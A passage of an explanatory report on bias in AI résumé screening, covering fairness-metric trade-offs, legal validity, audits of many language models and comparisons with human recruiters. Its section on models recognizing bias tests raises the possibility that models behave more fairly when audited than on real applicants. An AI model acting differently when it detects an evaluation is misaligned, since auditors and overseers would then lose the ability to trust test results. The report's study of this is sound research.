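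Equal error rates give qualified people the same chance of passing in both groups. But Group B's selection rate is then 0.76 times the other group's (the impact ratio), and a pass is weaker evidence that a Group B applicant is qualified, which gives recruiters a reason to discount it. A stricter cut-off for Group B makes a pass equally strong evidence in both groups, but nearly half of Group B's qualified applicants then fail. A looser cut-off for Group B equalizes the selection rates, but it passes a third of the group's unqualified applicants.

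A better tool would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why while studying software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In hiring terms, if p is a group's base rate and v is the share of those passed who are qualified, then:

unqualified pass rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × qualified pass rate

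In Group A, the share of unqualified applicants who pass is 1 × 0.25 × 80%, or 20%. If 80% of those who pass in Group B are also qualified (v), and 80% of its qualified applicants pass, then its unqualified pass rate must be 0.43 × 0.25 × 80%, or about 9%. That rate cannot be 20% while 30% of Group B's applicants are qualified (p) and the other two figures stay the same.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions. A given score must mean the same probability of success in each group, the average score of qualified people must be the same in each group, and so must the average score of unqualified people. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The result also applies to recruiters who estimate applicants' chances, so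 it isn't a reason to prefer them to software.

Equal selection rates are even harder to combine with the other aims. A perfect tool would pass 50 people from Group A and 30 from Group B, so it would fail the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.60. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that when base rates differ, selection rates and error rates can both be equal only if the tool passes qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

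The conflict matters less when base rates are close. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues that people who use these tools are often satisfied with approximate equality. If 45 people in Group B were qualified instead of 30, equal error rates would produce differences that few employers would worry about. The tool would pass 50% of Group A and 47% of Group B, and of those who passed, 80% in Group A and 77% in Group B would be qualified.

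Separate cut-offs are also mostly a theoretical remedy in the United States, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. But a single cut-off can also disadvantage one group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with the same base rates of 50% and 30%, in which a score means the same thing in both groups. At every shared cut-off, qualified people in the group with the lower base rate were more likely to be rejected than qualified people in the other group.

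In practice, the employer can't measure the base rates, because it has performance records only for the people it hired. Past decisions are a poor substitute if they were biased. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes a study of age discrimination by Sariola and colleagues, who adjusted hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. Models trained on the adjusted data looked unbiased by the usual measures, but a 10% disparity remained once the researchers corrected for bias in the labels used to test them.

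### Whether the score predicts anything

Selection rates can differ for a good reason, so US law also considers validity, which is whether the score reflects what the job requires. Burrows regards this as the test that applies to any screening device under civil rights law, old or new. The EEOC guidelines accept three kinds of evidence. The payroll employer could show that applicants with higher scores later made fewer mistakes at work, that the tool tests applicants on real payroll tasks, or that it measures a trait that matters in the job, such as attention to detail. Evidence good enough to justify using the score as a pass mark may not justify using it to rank all applicants.

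A tool can pass every bias test and still have no validity. For example, a tool could score each résumé by an arbitrary calculation on the number of letters in it. With enough applicants, men and women would probably pass at about the same rate, and swapping one name for another of the same length would not change the score. But the tool would reject good applicants for no reason. If several employers used it, it would reject the same people each time, whereas a coin toss would give them a new chance at each employer.

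The guidelines wouldn't require this employer to justify its tool. According to the EEOC guide, employers must produce evidence of validity only when a procedure has adverse impact. An applicant could have a strong complaint about such a tool but no discrimination claim.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* tested eight general AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on fictitious résumés. All of them distinguished broadly between strong and weak applications. But when the study mismatched résumés and jobs or manipulated keywords, several of the models that had seemed relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant from irrelevant experience. The study calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality", in which a model seems unbiased because it barely distinguishes between candidates and so has little opportunity to favor one group.

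A valid score also has to be reasonably stable. The study cites an audit by Rhea and colleagues of Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial tools that predict personality. The tools' results changed substantially with irrelevant details such as the résumé's file format. Instability also makes paired-résumé tests harder to interpret, because some pairs will receive different decisions regardless of the names on them. A tester can measure the instability by submitting the same résumé several times.

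If the EEOC rescinds its guidelines, employers will still have to justify a tool that has a disparate impact, but they will no longer have the agency's method for proving validity. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) calls it an open question whether courts will keep using the guidelines' approach to decide what counts as proof.

### What a name leaves out

A name can suggest class, region or when a family immigrated, as well as race or sex. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites research by Gaddis, who found that people see a Black or White name as less strongly racial if highly educated mothers of that race often give it to their children. Two researchers testing the same tool could therefore find different callback gaps if they chose different names. A gap still shows that the tool treated otherwise identical applicants differently, but race may not be the whole reason.

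Removing names from résumés doesn't remove every cue to ethnicity. Chen and Xiao gave nine language models résumés that differed only in a section on activities and interests, and the models identified the intended ethnic background about 76% of the time. This did not clearly affect their suitability scores, which differed on average by less than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority and Anglo candidates. Dialect may matter more. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work in which models made racially biased decisions from dialect alone. A test that only changes the names on résumés in standard English can't detect dialect bias, which could affect applicants in recorded interviews.

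Names also indicate little about age and almost nothing about disability or career gaps. A tester can vary other details, such as a graduation year or membership of a disability organization, but some of these changes affect the applicant's apparent qualifications. Adding a two-year career gap, for example, usually means removing two years of experience, so the two résumés no longer describe equally experienced people. Comparing outcomes for disabled and non-disabled applicants requires employers to know who is disabled, and often they don't. The EEOC guidelines call for employers to keep records by race and sex, but don't cover age or disability discrimination.

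## What tests of language models have found

Early tests of language models in hiring gave conflicting results on which groups the models favored. Tests of newer models have mostly found small gaps in favor of Black and female candidates, or no gap larger than chance could explain. But the results depend on the question, the rest of the prompt and how the tester signals race or sex. These tests examine models on their own, not the finished products that vendors sell.

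### Early tests that disagreed

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar they are. They added names to 554 résumés and selected those that each model rated most similar to job descriptions in nine occupations. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, and women's names in only 11.1%. Black men fared worst. These percentages measure how often a group did better, not by how much, so they can't be compared with a gap in callback rates. They also depended on the choice of names, and matching names differently for how common they are in written text could change which race did better in most tests.

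Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, had GPT-3.5 score résumés for ten occupations under 32 different names. The model gave modestly lower scores to women for male-dominated jobs and to people of color for jobs with a high share of White workers.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues gave several models applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district. In contrast to other studies, the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports that the models slightly favored women and non-White candidates.

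VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which An and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned experience, education and skills to about 361,000 fictitious résumés and had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, assess them. The models favored women but put Black men at a disadvantage. A test that only averages results separately by race and by sex could miss a penalty that falls on Black men alone.

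### How the gap changed in later models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on the same job postings. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, had a 2.12-point callback gap in favor of White names. The researchers also compared men with women, in 48,048 pairs per model.

In this table, a positive number is a callback gap in favor of White or male candidates, and a negative number is a gap in favor of Black or female candidates. "n.s." means the gap isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

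| Model | Share advanced in race test | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
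| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the later models significantly favored White or male candidates. Nine of the 13 favored Black candidates, though the gaps for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models with results for sex favored women.

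Most of these gaps are small. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest race gap, advanced about 40.5% of candidates with White names and 43.5% of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.93. In the table, only Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap fails the four-fifths rule. The model advanced about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal. In post-training, a developer further trains a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. On this explanation, GPT-3.5 reproduced the bias in its source text, post-training overcorrected for it in the next models, and developers have since moved closer to neutrality. The results for the OpenAI models fit this explanation, moving from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. Gaebler and colleagues also suspected post-training.

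It remains a hypothesis, because neither group reports comparing the same model before and after post-training. Gao and colleagues also argue that racial and gender bias share a mechanism, since models that favor White candidates also tend to favor men. That pattern comes almost entirely from GPT-3.5. The correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, but roughly zero without GPT-3.5.

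GPT-3.5 is also the only 2023 model in the comparison, and it may not represent its generation. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, all from 2023. Overall, the seven were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Some models may therefore have favored women before the reversal that Gao and colleagues describe.

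### A test that found no clear gap

The format of the question could also explain why studies disagree. Lukk (2026) found that models deciding on charitable aid favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same thing happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

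For hiring, the researchers used 12 invented résumés and 40 names that signaled an applicant's sex and race. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, decided whether to shortlist it, and ranked applications in groups of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, 12 of them about hiring. In each format and field, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men.

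If names made no difference, about two of the 36 comparisons would look significant at the 5% level by chance. After a correction for this, none was significant, and the reversal between rating and ranking didn't appear. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings averaged 0.047 points higher than White applicants', with a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.092. The callback gap was 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

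A study can also find nothing because it is too small or too crude. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by planting disparities, which means adding a bias of known size to the data and seeing whether the analysis finds it. They did this with the triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Disparity the analysis found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
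| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities but could not reliably distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The disputed gaps are about the size of the smaller two.

They also used an equivalence test, which gives better evidence about small gaps. An ordinary significance test asks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. An equivalence test asks whether they rule out a gap larger than some chosen margin. The researchers set the margin for rankings at 0.067 positions, the largest ranking penalty in Lukk's study. After they had collected extra data, the estimated difference between Black and White applicants in hiring was 0.008 positions, with a standard error of 0.027. The equivalence test uses a 90% confidence interval:

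0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to 0.052

Both ends of the interval are within 0.067 of zero, so the data rule out a gap as large as the one in the charity study, but not a smaller one. The researchers disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing their first estimate. For ratings, the data are consistent with a gap of up to 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090. In lending and triage, the ranking tests weren't precise enough to rule out a penalty of the size Lukk found.

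These results conflict less with Gao and colleagues' than they appear to. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, which advanced Black candidates 1.04 points more often in the first study and rated them very slightly higher in the second, though that difference could be chance. Some of the contrast may come from the range of applications, since Gao and colleagues used thousands of postings and Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 résumés for hiring. If most of the 12 were clearly strong or clearly weak, a name would rarely have changed the decision.

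Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a bias that their own test had created. When they reworded the instructions, ratings for Black applicants seemed to fall by 0.32 points relative to White applicants. A scheduling error caused this by pairing Black names with weaker applications more often. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording was about 0.01 points.

### The order of the résumés

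In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the candidate listed first in a group of four gained 0.11 positions in the rankings. In standardized units, this effect was 0.094, about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, which was 0.049. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, although the study's title suggests that the design of an audit matters more than the applicant's race or sex.

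Other models favor the candidate listed last. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B on pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified. All four models chose the better candidate more often when that résumé came second. With DeepSeek and Nemotron, a weaker candidate listed second was more likely to be chosen than the stronger one. When the models chose among four candidates, the strongest was chosen most often when listed last.

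Researchers can shuffle the order of résumés so that it favors no group on average, but an employer that pastes a batch into a chatbot may not. If the employer sorts them by surname, any effect of order could favor some ethnic groups over others, because some initials are more common in some groups.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a bias test may behave more carefully than it would when screening real applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran measured how often models recognize such tests by showing each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asking what the request had been for. In the most transparent version, the four candidates had the same résumé but different names. The models called this a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when answering in their own words and 100% of the time when choosing from a list of possible purposes.

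The researchers also disguised the test by giving the four candidates résumés of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at each level. Only 2% of the open answers then identified a bias test. With a list of possible purposes, the figure was 70%, but it was 74% for groups of résumés that involved no racial comparison, so the list had probably suggested the answer.

In the transparent version, the models ranked all four candidates equal every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties may be due to the matching résumés rather than a deliberate effort to appear fair. Either way, a test that always ends in a tie can't show which group a model would favor in a real choice.

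This problem may be less serious for tests that show one candidate at a time, as Gao and colleagues' did. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked about requests with a single application, none of the open answers described the request as a bias test.

### Caste and ethnic names

Roy and colleagues also tested surnames that signal caste in India. Using résumés for 14 jobs, they compared scores under surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, with scores under other surnames. They found no significant overall difference in any of the four models.

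Individual scores could still differ sharply. For one IT résumé that lacked two required qualifications, GPT-OSS gave "Pooja Nadar," whose surname is associated with the protected groups, 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. The researchers chose these examples afterward from a large number of scores, so they are better evidence of instability than of caste bias, though either could hurt an applicant.

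A parallel test used 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron showed 29. For example, its median score for the same orthopedic surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's introduction describes "little or no bias in any of the LLMs," which understates the differences in Nemotron's scores.

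The models showed much stronger stereotypes about occupations when they invented people than when they scored detailed résumés. When Roy and colleagues asked them to invent names for people in various occupations, only 8% to 11% of the surnames were associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which make up about 29% of the population. Fewer than 1% of the invented orthopedic surgeons were women, compared with more than 90% of the obstetrician-gynecologists.

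### How the question changes the answer

The same model can favor women on one question and men on another. Gerszberg and colleagues asked models separately how qualified a candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Most of the models rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The pay gap was less than three cents on the dollar across all industries, and an audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed it.

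Forcing a choice between two people can also change the result. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, asked several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the interview for each of 332,044 job postings. Most models tended to choose the man, especially for better-paid jobs. Women were chosen less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in those associated with women. When a model has to pick between equal candidates, a stereotype about the job may be the only thing left to separate them. This is consistent with Chen and Xiao's finding that a large disparity disappeared once models could declare a tie.

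Yes-or-no decisions can miss effects that scores would show. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from résumés for each of the 14 jobs. Nemotron gave the résumés a lower average score out of 100 for every job, but became less likely to shortlist the candidate for only two. If losing three required qualifications seldom changes a yes to a no, changing a name is unlikely to do so either. A test that finds no callback gap in such a model is therefore weak evidence that names don't affect it.

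### Realistic prompts and other cues

Most tests use short, plain prompts, though employers often use more detailed ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias with simple prompts that told models not to discriminate, as they report in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's race gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points, despite the same instructions.

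These racial gaps all favored Black candidates. The gaps by sex were generally smaller and favored women. The gaps were about as large after the researchers removed phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds from Meta's page. They disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' explanations never mentioned race or sex.

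This is a reason for caution about Vohra and Ravikiran's result, since their prompts were only a few sentences long and named no employer. However, the models they tested are newer and may be less sensitive to such details. Karvonen and Marks's prompts weren't fully realistic either, because most lacked a detailed job description. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment with job advertisements suggests that job descriptions can also affect how a model treats different groups.

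Results also depend on how a test signals a candidate's identity. In Gerszberg and colleagues' test, the pay gaps for the smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral were about twice as large when pronouns after a neutral name signaled the candidate's sex as when the first name did. *Fairness Is Not Enough* found that one Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. Comparing only racial groups with each other could miss a penalty that applies to all of them.

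A college can also signal an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added a line mentioning alumni groups at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. The models favored candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse. They could have been responding to the colleges rather than to race, but a further experiment suggests that race played a part.

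In that experiment, the researchers changed the models' internal calculations. They ran prompts about Black and White people through each model and measured the average difference in its internal activity between the two groups. When the model then read a résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint between the groups. They had calculated this adjustment from separate prompts that signaled race directly, but it still greatly reduced the gap between the colleges. Across all the tests, it usually brought gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so an employer that uses a closed model such as ChatGPT can't apply it.

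### Preference for AI-written résumés

A screening model may also favor applicants who used AI to write their résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely available. Models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its text. Each model then compared its own summary with the original, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger one.

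The researchers measured self-preference as the chance that a model chose its own summary minus the chance that it chose the person's. After they controlled for features of the writing such as length, tone and complexity, the figure for the larger models was 67% to 82%. If p is the chance that a model chooses its own summary, then for GPT-4o, which had the highest figure:

p − (1 − p) = 0.82, so p = 0.91

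GPT-4o therefore chose its own version about nine times in ten.

The larger models may simply write better summaries, and statistical controls can't capture everything that makes writing good. To check this, Xu and colleagues had 18 people judge samples from three of the models without knowing who wrote them. Even when the judges thought the human summary was better, the models consistently chose their own.

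"Self-preference" may still be the wrong name for much of this effect, since the models may mostly favor the style of AI writing, whichever model produced it. In comparisons between two models' summaries, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own, but none of the three models showed a significant self-preference once the researchers took human judgments of quality into account. If so, an applicant would gain by using any good model and wouldn't need to guess which one the employer had.

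Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each shortlist had four places for ten résumés, an original and an AI-assisted version for each of five people. The AI-assisted versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because real applicants have different qualifications, whereas each résumé in the simulation was paired with one that differed only in style.

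Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced self-preference from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. Combining each model's vote with those of two much smaller models reduced it to 30% or less. The smaller models had shown little preference for their own writing, but that doesn't mean they assess applicants well, and some of the improvement may have come from making the choice more random.

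Writing with AI isn't a protected trait, so favoring applicants who do it isn't disparate treatment. But it could cause a disparate impact if, for example, older applicants used AI less.

### From a model to a product

Besides running a language model, a vendor's product may remove names, break the résumé into fields, add its own instructions, combine several scores and apply a cut-off. These steps could remove a gap that researchers found in the model, or create one that they didn't find. An employer therefore can't tell whether a product is fair from a test of its model alone.

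Whether a gap in scores affects who gets through depends on the employer's cut-off. Roy and colleagues calculated the cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions, which was 56 for Nemotron and 73 for GPT-OSS. Nemotron's median scores for the surgeon's résumé, 78 and 85, are both well above 56, so the gap would matter only if the employer ranked the applicants or set a higher cut-off. GPT-OSS gave the IT résumé scores of 55 and 78, which are on either side of its cut-off, so a change of surname would decide whether the applicant got through.

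Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Gao and colleagues' results from June 2026 were for DeepSeek-V3.1, which favored women by 2.12 points. By November, Roy and colleagues were reporting on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A vendor can replace the model in a product without changing the product's name, so an earlier audit may no longer describe the system that applicants face.

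## Whether software discriminates more or less than recruiters

Whether a screening tool treats applicants more fairly than recruiters depends partly on how biased the recruiters are. The best measurements of their bias come from paired-résumé tests on real employers.

### How employers treat identical résumés

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Employers called back 9.65% of résumés with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. A White name brought as many extra callbacks as about eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for White names from 8.5% to 10.8%, but for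 Black names only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could be due to chance.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), by Kline, Rose and Walters, describes a far larger test. Between October 2019 and April 2021, they sent about 83,600 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. The callback rate was 25.1% for White names and 23.0% for Black names. This 2.1-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.92, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The callback rate was 0.6 points lower for applicants whose graduation dates implied an age over 40.

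Discrimination varied widely between employers. Kline and colleagues estimate that the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expected no more than about one of the 23 to be a mistake. Men and women had almost the same average callback rate, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women. A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), named the companies and graded 97 of them. White applicants were on average 24% more likely than Black applicants to get a callback at companies with the worst grade, and 3% more likely at those with the best.

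These were not purely human decisions. Of the 108 companies, 83 ran their hiring websites through outside providers, which often advertise automated screening. But the racial gap differed little from one provider to another, with a standard deviation of 0.59 points, compared with 1.85 points across companies. Squaring the ratio gives the share of the variation between companies that the provider accounts for:

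(0.59 ÷ 1.85)² ≈ 0.10, or 10%

The paper reports 0.1%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. With either figure, the choice of provider explains little of why some companies discriminated much more than others. Screening software could still have widened or narrowed the gap by a similar amount at every company.

Companies that made their callbacks from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an employer might reduce discrimination by making its hiring more consistent, with or without software.

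In Gao and colleagues' similar test of language models, GPT-3.5 showed almost the same gap as these employers, while none of the later models significantly favored White names. That is encouraging for software, but the two tests measured different things. The models answered one question about a résumé, whereas a callback also depends on later steps, such as whether a busy store manager finds time to call.

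### The argument that software is easier to inspect

The strongest case for software is that it makes discrimination easier to find and prove, as Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. This case holds even if the software is biased. A recruiter who rejects someone may not know her own reasons, or may give false ones. With a model, an investigator can resubmit the same application with one detail changed, as often as necessary.

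Someone also has to decide separately what the software predicts, which past examples it learns from and which details it may use, while a recruiter makes such choices all at once. If employers and vendors keep the model, its data and records of these choices, an outside investigator with access to them can change one choice at a time and see which produces the disparity.

Testing software for discrimination could be much easier than testing employers. Kline and colleagues aimed to send 1,000 applications to each company but could still estimate only an average gap. They couldn't tell which rejected applicants would have succeeded under another name, because a recruiter shown the same application twice might remember the first. With a model that always gives the same answer to the same application, an investigator could change the names on an employer's real applications and list everyone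 whose result changed.

Inspecting the weights that a model gives to each detail can establish that it is biased, but only a comparison with recruiters can establish whether applicants would be better off without it. Cowgill (2020) points out in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that a model that counts inexperience against applicants can still help inexperienced people if recruiters had penalized them more heavily. In Cowgill's own hiring experiment, a characteristic's weight and the software's effect on people who had it often pointed in opposite directions.

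### Software that chose whom to interview

In Cowgill's experiment, a large company hiring software engineers trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and picked out roughly 800 with at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 got an interview automatically, and the rest went through the usual human screening. Interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

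Applicants whom the model chose but the recruiters would have rejected passed their interviews 37% of the time, and were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both had chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, judged by how much code they added and deleted, which is a rough measure.

There is much less evidence on discrimination. Cowgill lists women and racial minorities among those who gained, along with graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. But the 2020 draft gives no figures for women or minorities, and its section on differences between groups is blank. The experiment used the model only to add interviews. Applicants with low scores still went to a recruiter, so the results don't show who would lose out if the software could reject people.

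Cowgill also suggests how a model trained on prejudiced decisions could become less prejudiced than the people who made them. Recruiters are inconsistent, and the times they depart from their usual preference provide evidence that the preference is wrong. Suppose payroll recruiters repeatedly choose which of two applicants to interview, one from a famous college and one from an obscure college. If interviewed, 30% of the famous college's graduates would get an offer, compared with 60% of the obscure college's. The model is trained only on who received an offer.

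| Recruiters choose the obscure college's graduate | Offers to famous college's graduates, per 100 choices | Offers to obscure college's graduates, per 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 80 × 0.3 = 24 | 20 × 0.6 = 12 |
| 40% of the time | 60 × 0.3 = 18 | 40 × 0.6 = 24 |

In the top row, the recruiters are so consistent that the model learns to prefer the famous college, as they do. In the bottom row, they still choose the famous college's graduates most of the time, but the model learns to prefer the obscure college. The model can correct the recruiters' bias only if they are inconsistent enough, and even then it can fail if the interviewers share their prejudice. Recruiters might be inconsistent about colleges but consistently prejudiced about race, in which case the model would correct the first bias and keep the second.

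### A simulation on past applications

Li and colleagues report the clearest figures on race, but these come from a simulation. Compared with the firm's recruiters, their conventional model would have more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees, while the model that gave credit for uncertainty about an applicant would have more than doubled it. Both models would have selected more women for interviews than the recruiters did. An early version of the study used nearly 90,000 applications that the firm received over 40 months, according to MIT Sloan.

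Such a simulation is hard to judge because nobody knows how applicants who were never interviewed would have done. Recruiters may have seen something in a résumé that the models missed. Li and colleagues could test this because the firm assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have done better than those whom lenient recruiters let through, but they did not. Among applicants who were interviewed, recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship to who was hired, while those with high scores from either model were much more likely to be hired.

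Applicants had to pass the firm's interviews to be hired, so interviewers' prejudice could affect this measure of quality. The favorable result on race may also not apply to most hiring software, because it did not come from the conventional design, which Li and colleagues describe as typical.

### Scoring recorded interviews

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer field experiment on a commercial interview platform that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used. Starting in April 2024, the researchers advertised real jobs in the United States for programmers, web designers and content creators. Applicants recorded answers to set questions, and both the platform's AI and professional recruiters scored 1,019 of these interviews against the same criteria.

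The two produced noticeably different shortlists. In this table, "minority" means mostly Black and Hispanic applicants.

| | All who were scored | Recruiters' top quarter | AI's top quarter | AI's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 48.1% | 42.2% |
| Minority applicants | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% | 42.0% |

Avery and colleagues present this as evidence that the AI may promote diversity, which it clearly would at an employer short of women. But it isn't evidence that the recruiters were the biased ones, because their shortlist was closer to the mix of people who applied. Dividing each sex's share of the top quarter by its share of the pool gives an impact ratio:

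Recruiters, women relative to men: (37.1 ÷ 41) ÷ (62.9 ÷ 59) ≈ 0.85

AI, men relative to women: (48.1 ÷ 59) ÷ (51.9 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.64

The recruiters would pass the four-fifths rule and the AI would fail it, with men as the disadvantaged group. Whether this is unfair to men depends on whether the women gave better interviews.

To find out whose scores were more accurate, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. An AI score one standard deviation higher went with a chance of having a new job or role that was 7 percentage points higher, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' score. When the analysis included both scores, the AI's kept nearly all of its predictive value and the recruiters' lost most of theirs. But both were weak predictors, with the AI's score accounting for only 2% of the variation in who had a new job and the recruiters' for less than 1%. Finding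 a new job also depends on other employers' decisions, and some of those employers may have used the same platform.

In the study, the scores predicted success about equally well for men and women. But men and women with the same score may still have differed in how well they went on to do, and without knowing whether they did, one can't call the AI's preference for women justified.

Part of the difference between the shortlists may arise because the AI scored a written transcript, while the recruiters watched or listened to the applicants and so had many more cues to sex, race and accent. An employer might get some of the same effect by giving recruiters transcripts. Other differences are harder to remove. The recruiters' scores for later answers closely followed their score for the first, with correlations above 0.80, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. The recruiters' scores also drifted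 over the working day.

### Software that conducts the interview

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested software that interviewed applicants but left every hiring decision to human recruiters. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines, to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after a month. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also about half as likely to report discrimination based on sex. These reports reflect applicants' impressions, and since people made all the decisions, they can't show whether software would select more fairly.

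None of these studies found that recruiters chose better candidates than software did, so human screening is hard to defend on grounds of quality. The evidence on discrimination is weaker and less consistent. It also comes from organizations that agreed to let researchers examine their hiring, and whose screening tools may be better than most.

### One model at many employers

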